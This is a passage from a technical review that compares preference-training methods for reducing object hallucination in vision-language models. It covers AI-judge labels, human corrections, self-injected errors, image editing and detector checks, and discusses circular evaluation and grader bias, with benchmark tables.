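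One RLAIF-V experiment comes close to a fair test of how much label quality matters. With the same judge, training on claim-by-claim scores led to a hallucination rate on Object HalBench more than 30 points lower than training on overall scores did. The two scoring methods also select somewhat different pairs, but a gap this large shows that label quality can matter a great deal.

### Silkie and its baselines

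Silkie is Qwen-VL-Chat trained with DPO on VLFeedback, with GPT-4V's ratings as labels. Li and colleagues also tried three ways of using the dataset without those ratings. In the first, they treated the longest answer as the preferred one and a random shorter answer as the rejected one. In the second, they always treated GPT-4V's answer as the preferred one. In the third, they used no comparisons and trained the model to imitate GPT-4V's answers.

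| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MMHal-Bench score | MME perception | MM-Vet | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 1439.1 | 45.7 | 40.0 |
| DPO, longest answer chosen | 2.73 | 1333.5 | 46.8 | 37.4 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer chosen | 2.76 | 1210.0 | 45.9 | 37.7 |
| Imitation of GPT-4V's answers | 3.30 | 1582.5 | 50.7 | 38.9 |
| DPO with GPT-4V's ratings (Silkie) | 3.02 | 1539.6 | 49.9 | 42.5 |

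MMHal-Bench scores run from 0 to 6, and higher is better in every column. MM-Vet tests several visual abilities together, and MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images. The score of 3.30 is matched to its version of the model by inference, because Li and colleagues list only five MMHal-Bench scores for six versions. The version without a score was probably trained on another dataset, ShareGPT4V, which they discuss only in connection with MME and MM-Vet. The MathVista column relies on the same assumption.

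Silkie's improvement on MMHal-Bench is small. Its average score rose by 0.13 across 96 questions, a total of about 12 grade points, which is equivalent to two answers moving from the lowest grade to the highest. Shorter answers don't explain the improvement, since Silkie's averaged 27.3 words and the original model's averaged 22.3.

Both DPO baselines without ratings lowered the MMHal-Bench score, so neither a preference for long answers nor a preference for GPT-4V's answers explains Silkie's result. Both also lowered the MME score. Li and colleagues attribute this drop, at least for the GPT-4V baseline, to detailed answers that ignored the required format.

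These runs still differ from Silkie in more than their labels. If every model in VLFeedback's pool was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4V's answer was available for only about a third of the prompts. Li and colleagues also found that the models in both baselines overfitted easily. One could separate these effects by relabelling each of Silkie's own pairs by length and then training on them.

The imitation baseline is harder to reconcile with a large role for the judge. If the score of 3.30 is right, copying GPT-4V's answers improved the MMHal-Bench result about three times as much as learning from its ratings. The ratings helped more with reasoning, where Silkie gained 2.5 points on MathVista and the imitation model lost about one.

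GPT-4V also wrote some of the answers used to train Silkie. It rated its own answers far higher than any other model's, so they must often have been the chosen answers. Retraining without them would show how much Silkie gains from GPT-4V's ratings alone.

### GPT-4V's ratings and human corrections

Li and colleagues compared their labels with human ones by training Qwen-VL-Chat on two datasets of 1,400 pairs. One was RLHF-V, in which people had corrected the false phrases in a model's answers. The researchers built the other by drawing 1,400 prompts at random from VLFeedback and pairing the highest-rated answer to each with the lowest-rated.

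The human data from RLHF-V improved the MMHal-Bench result but lowered scores on MM-Vet and on the cognition part of MME, which includes coding and mathematics. The VLFeedback pairs improved MME perception and MM-Vet, and left MMHal-Bench and MME cognition roughly unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V's preferences improve performance more broadly, and attribute the lower scores from RLHF-V to its narrow scope.

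This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. The two answers in an RLHF-V pair are identical except for the corrected phrases, so the label directly identifies the hallucination. The other dataset pairs the best and worst of four answers from different models, and these can differ in length, style, helpfulness and accuracy at once.

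The sample size also favoured the human data. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that performance hardly changed until they used about a fifth of VLFeedback, or about 80,000 pairs. The comparison used a sample of only 1,400, so it shows that human corrections work with little data, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4V's ratings could reduce hallucination with more data.

Having people relabel the same VLFeedback pairs would be a cleaner test. GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of sampled comparisons, and on 83.1% of 100 comparisons in an earlier check in *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023). So relabelling would change perhaps a fifth of the labels, and probably fewer among pairs of the best and worst answers, where the ratings are furthest apart.

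### Injecting errors without a judge

Another way to estimate the judge's contribution is to do without one and make the rejected answer worse on purpose. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents APASI, a method that uses only the model being trained. The model's description of an image becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer is the same description with about a fifth of its sentences replaced by invented ones, mostly towards the end, where hallucinations are most common.

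Each invented sentence is about an object that often appears with the objects already mentioned. A program finds these objects by counting which ones occur together in the model's own descriptions. It then starts a sentence with a fixed phrase, such as "There is a", followed by the object's name, and the model completes it without the image.

Training on 23,000 pairs with injected errors lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that contained a hallucinated object from 51.0% to 38.1%. Training on 130,000 pairs lowered it to 23.2%, close to the 20.8% that Lu and colleagues list for RLAIF-V, which uses claim-by-claim labels. A large supply of injected errors can therefore come close to claim-by-claim labels on this test. The method also lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's rate from 44.4% to 23.8%.

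The design of the errors mattered a great deal:

| Rejected answer (23,000 pairs) | Answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.0% |
| Sentence about an object that often appears in such scenes | 38.1% |
| Sentence about a random object | 44.4% |
| Only the object's name replaced | 49.6% |
| Sentence written without naming an object to invent | 66.7% |

The last version left the model worse than it was before training. Lu and colleagues explain that many of the rejected answers were no worse than the chosen ones, because the model does not reliably hallucinate when given only the previous text.

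Even in the best version, the program checks only that the description does not mention the injected object, not that the object is absent from the image. In Lee's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions left out about a fifth of the real objects, so some of the "invented" sentences must be true, and training on them teaches the model not to mention something that is there. Choosing objects that fit the scene makes this error more likely. The model may also learn to recognise rejected answers by their fixed opening phrases, but this can't explain the whole gain, since random objects with the same phrases achieved only half of it.

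APASI teaches a model not to add objects merely because they suit the scene. It can't directly remove an error already in the chosen description, because the same error usually appears in the rejected one. It also doesn't seem to help with direct questions, as the F1 score on POPE fell slightly, from 85.9% to 85.0%, with the larger dataset.

### Making the picture harder or easier to see

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) orders each pair by the quality of the visual input the model received for each answer. It finds the most relevant region of the image using the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its answer. The chosen answer is the model's response to the image together with an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer is its response when the region is partly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts an answer based on the clean image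 with one based on a noisy copy.

Their comparison with human labels controls for more than Li and colleagues' does. They took the prompts from RLHF-V, replaced the human corrections with their own pairs, and compared their method with plain DPO on the human corrections. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 26.7% with their pairs and to 34.5% with the human ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 29.0% to 24.9% with their pairs but rose slightly to 29.3% with the human ones.

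The comparison uses the same base models and prompts but different answers and a different loss. Zhang and colleagues add a term that rewards the model for relying on the enlarged region. Without it, LLaVA's rate was 33.1%, not far below the result for plain DPO on human corrections. Removing either kind of pair had a similar effect. In the same set of tests, the full method's rate was 29.3%, compared with 26.7% in the main results, so part of the advantage may be variation between runs.

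These pairs can train a model to use details that it can detect but tends not to use. They can't correct a mistake that the model makes even with an enlarged view, because the mistake then appears in the chosen answer. No one checks that the chosen answer is more accurate, either. If the model doesn't use the erased region, both answers may be equally good, in which case the label is arbitrary.

### Editing objects out of the image

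In HII-DPO, Yang and colleagues mask an object that the scene strongly suggests, then apply their object detector to descriptions of the masked photographs. Both sentences in a pair continue the same text, so they differ only in whether they describe something that isn't in the photograph. The masking makes errors more likely, but which sentence is preferred still depends on the detector.

The results depend on the detector's confidence threshold. At the best threshold, 4.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench answers contained a hallucination, down from 52.7%. A lower threshold gave 7.2% and a higher one 9.3%.

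The masked images seem to add little on ordinary photographs. SENTINEL, an earlier method that also checks sentences with detectors, reached 5.5% in the same tests, a difference from HII-DPO of four or five answers out of 300. HII-DPO's advantage was much larger on masked images, where its model mentioned the missing object in 18.8% of descriptions, compared with 38.8% for SENTINEL's model. However, HII-DPO had trained on images made in the same way, though from different photographs. The method teaches a model not to infer an object from its surroundings. Its masks cover 80 object categories, so it does not directly train the model on colours, counts or positions.

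Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, edit the image, the question and the answer. Their method, EMPO, uses an image generator to remove or replace some of the objects in the image, and GPT-4o-mini to change the objects, attributes or relations mentioned in the question. For these two kinds of edit, the policy learns to give the same answer a higher probability with the original input than with the edited one. Because the answer doesn't change, its style can't reveal which input is preferred.

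EMPO also trains on pairs of different answers, and Wu and colleagues tried two sources for these. One was based on POVID, whose developers inserted errors into the rejected answers, and the other was the judge-labelled RLAIF-V dataset. Plain DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate from 52.3% to 48.9% with POVID and to 19.1% with RLAIF-V. The judge's labels can't account for the whole difference, because the RLAIF-V set is almost five times as large (81,342 pairs against 17,332) and the answers in the two sets come from different sources.

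With all three kinds of pair, EMPO reached 7.2% on RLAIF-V. Without the judge-labelled comparisons between answers, this rose to 11.2%, still well below plain DPO's 19.1%, so most of the gain remained. The judge still had some influence, because EMPO paired each edited image with an answer the judge had preferred.

### ViPSy: replacing the judge and the writer

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) has the most informative ablations. In its method, ViPSy, the policy writes several captions of an image, and an image generator makes a new picture from each caption. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares the new pictures with the original and lists the objects that recur. The policy then writes eight descriptions with this list as a hint, and the judge picks the most and least accurate. DPO trains the policy on that pair without the hint.

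On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the Object HalBench rate from 51.3% to 4.0% and the AMBER rate from 36.8% to 9.6%. The table breaks down the result using the average of five hallucination measures from the two benchmarks.

| Version of ViPSy | Average hallucination measure |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 |
| Full method | 3.7 |
| No hint | 7.1 |
| Answers written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
| Answers written by GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
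| Answers written by Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |

Without the hint, a strong judge choosing between the policy's own answers still achieved 84% of the full reduction. Having stronger models write the answers did much more harm than removing the hint, even though the same judge picked the pairs. A good judge is evidently not enough if the answers are unlike the policy's own, which agrees with the earlier evidence for on-policy answers.

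Nam and Jeong also tried two other judges. Qwen3-VL-30B agreed with the original judge on 98.4% of the selections and GPT-5 mini on 95.8%, and training on their choices gave similar results. Nam and Jeong conclude that the bias of any one judge does not dominate. A safer conclusion is that these three judges are interchangeable for this task, since judges that share a bias would also agree. The swap doesn't show what results a weak judge or random labels would have given.

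The gains were smaller on newer models. The average measure fell by 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but by only 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 9.5 to 8.2) and 22% for InternVL3.5-8B (from 8.7 to 6.8).

The table compares the methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B by the percentage of answers that contain a hallucination. Rows from different studies are not strictly comparable because the studies used different evaluations and amounts of data.

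| Training pairs | What decides the order | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| APASI, 23,000 pairs | Injected sentence | 51.0 → 38.1 | – |
| APASI, 130,000 pairs | Injected sentence | 51.0 → 23.2 | – |
| P²-DPO | Quality of the view | – | 36.4 → 26.7 |
| DPO on POVID | Injected errors | 52.3 → 48.9 | – |
| EMPO with POVID | Edits and injected errors | 52.3 → 38.1 | – |
| DPO on RLAIF-V | Judge | 52.3 → 19.1 | – |
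| EMPO with RLAIF-V | Edits and a judge | 52.3 → 7.2 | – |
| HII-DPO | Object detector | 52.7 → 4.0 | 35.5 → 13.5 |
| ViPSy | Judge | 51.3 → 4.0 | 36.8 → 9.6 |

The lowest hallucination rates all come from methods that use a model to check answers against the image. The check can be fairly simple, since an object detector did as well as a 72-billion-parameter judge on Object HalBench.

### Using the judge without DPO

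In best-of-$N$ sampling, a judge picks one of $N$ answers and the model is not trained, so any improvement over a random pick from the same answers comes from the judge's choice. In the RoVRM study, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER was about 13 points lower when the reward model chose among eight answers than when the model answered as usual. The judge accounts for roughly that whole drop if a random pick would have hallucinated about as often as the usual answer.

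This method can move a model only a limited distance, however. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of $N$ multiplies that answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, which is never more than $N$. The KL divergence from the original model is

$$\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because the average of $\log u$ for the best of $N$ answers is $-1/N$. For eight answers this is only 1.2. DPO and reinforcement learning have no such ceiling, and with a small $\beta$ they can move the policy much further. A comparison therefore says little about the methods unless it also reports how far each one moved the model.

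RoVRM allows a rough comparison of DPO, best-of-eight and reinforcement learning, because Wang and colleagues also ran DPO directly on the pairs that had trained their reward model. DPO's AMBER rate was about six or seven points lower than those of the other two methods, with or without the text and caption phases. But DPO learned from the original labels, while the other two depended on a reward model that had learned those labels imperfectly. SPA-VL's comparison of DPO with PPO has the same limitation.

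To compare the methods with the same reward model, one would sample answers from one policy, score them once, and use the scores both to pick the best answer and to build DPO pairs. For reinforcement learning, the same reward model would score fresh samples. Comparing Silkie with LLaVA-RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. LLaVA-RLHF's MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.76 to 2.05 with reinforcement learning, more than Silkie's did with DPO, but LLaVA-RLHF had a much weaker base model, a different reward model and human labels.

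### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if the grader shares the preferences of the judge that labelled the training pairs. Suppose that training improves the true quality of a model's answers by $\Delta_q$, and also moves them towards a style that the judge and the grader both overrate, which adds $\Delta_s$ to the grade. The grader then reports an improvement of

$$\Delta_q + \Delta_s.$$

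This can be large even if $\Delta_q$ is zero. Adding more test questions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Some of Silkie's gain on MMHal-Bench may come from the judge. GPT-4V wrote some of the candidate answers and labelled all the pairs, and GPT-4, a related model, grades the benchmark. In their 2023 paper on Silkie, Li and colleagues warned that GPT-4V's high ratings for its own answers might reflect a bias towards its own characteristics and detailed answers.

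The imitation baseline may benefit even more from this bias. In the preference-leakage experiments on text models, a related judge favoured students trained to copy its answers much more strongly than students trained on its labels. Some of the baseline's lead over Silkie on MMHal-Bench may therefore come from style.

Object HalBench avoids the problem of grader bias because it uses human labels of what is in each photograph. Wu and colleagues list the RLAIF-V researchers' results for Qwen-VL-Chat and Silkie. The share of answers with a hallucinated object was 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 27.1% for Silkie, a relative reduction of 33%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rates were 38.5% and 32.3%, a relative reduction of 16%, or about six questions. If grader bias were responsible for Silkie's gain, the reduction would probably be larger on MMHal-Bench. Silkie's improvement on invented objects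 therefore looks genuine. It is still unclear how much of it comes from GPT-4V's ratings, because Li and colleagues did not test the baselines on Object HalBench.

Other groups that tested the released RLAIF-V model also found that it described fewer objects that weren't in the image. Yang and colleagues measured a fall in hallucination rate from 52.7% to 7.8% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 15.7% on AMBER, and Nam and Jeong found almost the same. SynthAlign's large gain on MMHal-Bench, however, nearly disappeared on AMBER.

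RLAIF-V reduced invented objects but made answers to some visual questions worse. Both groups found that accuracy fell from about 47% to 35% on HallusionBench, whose questions are designed to expose visual illusions and reliance on prior knowledge. Nam and Jeong also found a drop from 61.9% to 42.4% on CV-Bench, another test of visual understanding. Lu and colleagues report a lower F1 score than the original model's on POPE (78.9% against 85.9%), but one about ten points higher on AMBER's yes/no questions. SENTINEL and ViPSy had similarly low rates of invented objects without the losses on HallusionBench and CV-Bench, so DPO does not inevitably cause these losses.

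Training can still overlap with a benchmark that uses human labels. Yang and colleagues chose the objects to mask from the same 80 MSCOCO categories that Object HalBench checks, and used a synonym dictionary in the style of that benchmark. A model could score well by learning to be cautious about those categories in particular. AMBER's coverage figure would help show whether this happened, but it is missing from the main results for HII-DPO and ViPSy.

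Human evaluation of complete answers avoids both the shared grader and the fixed list of objects. The annotators who checked RLAIF-V's answers for any kind of error found an improvement, but it was less than half as large as the one on Object HalBench.
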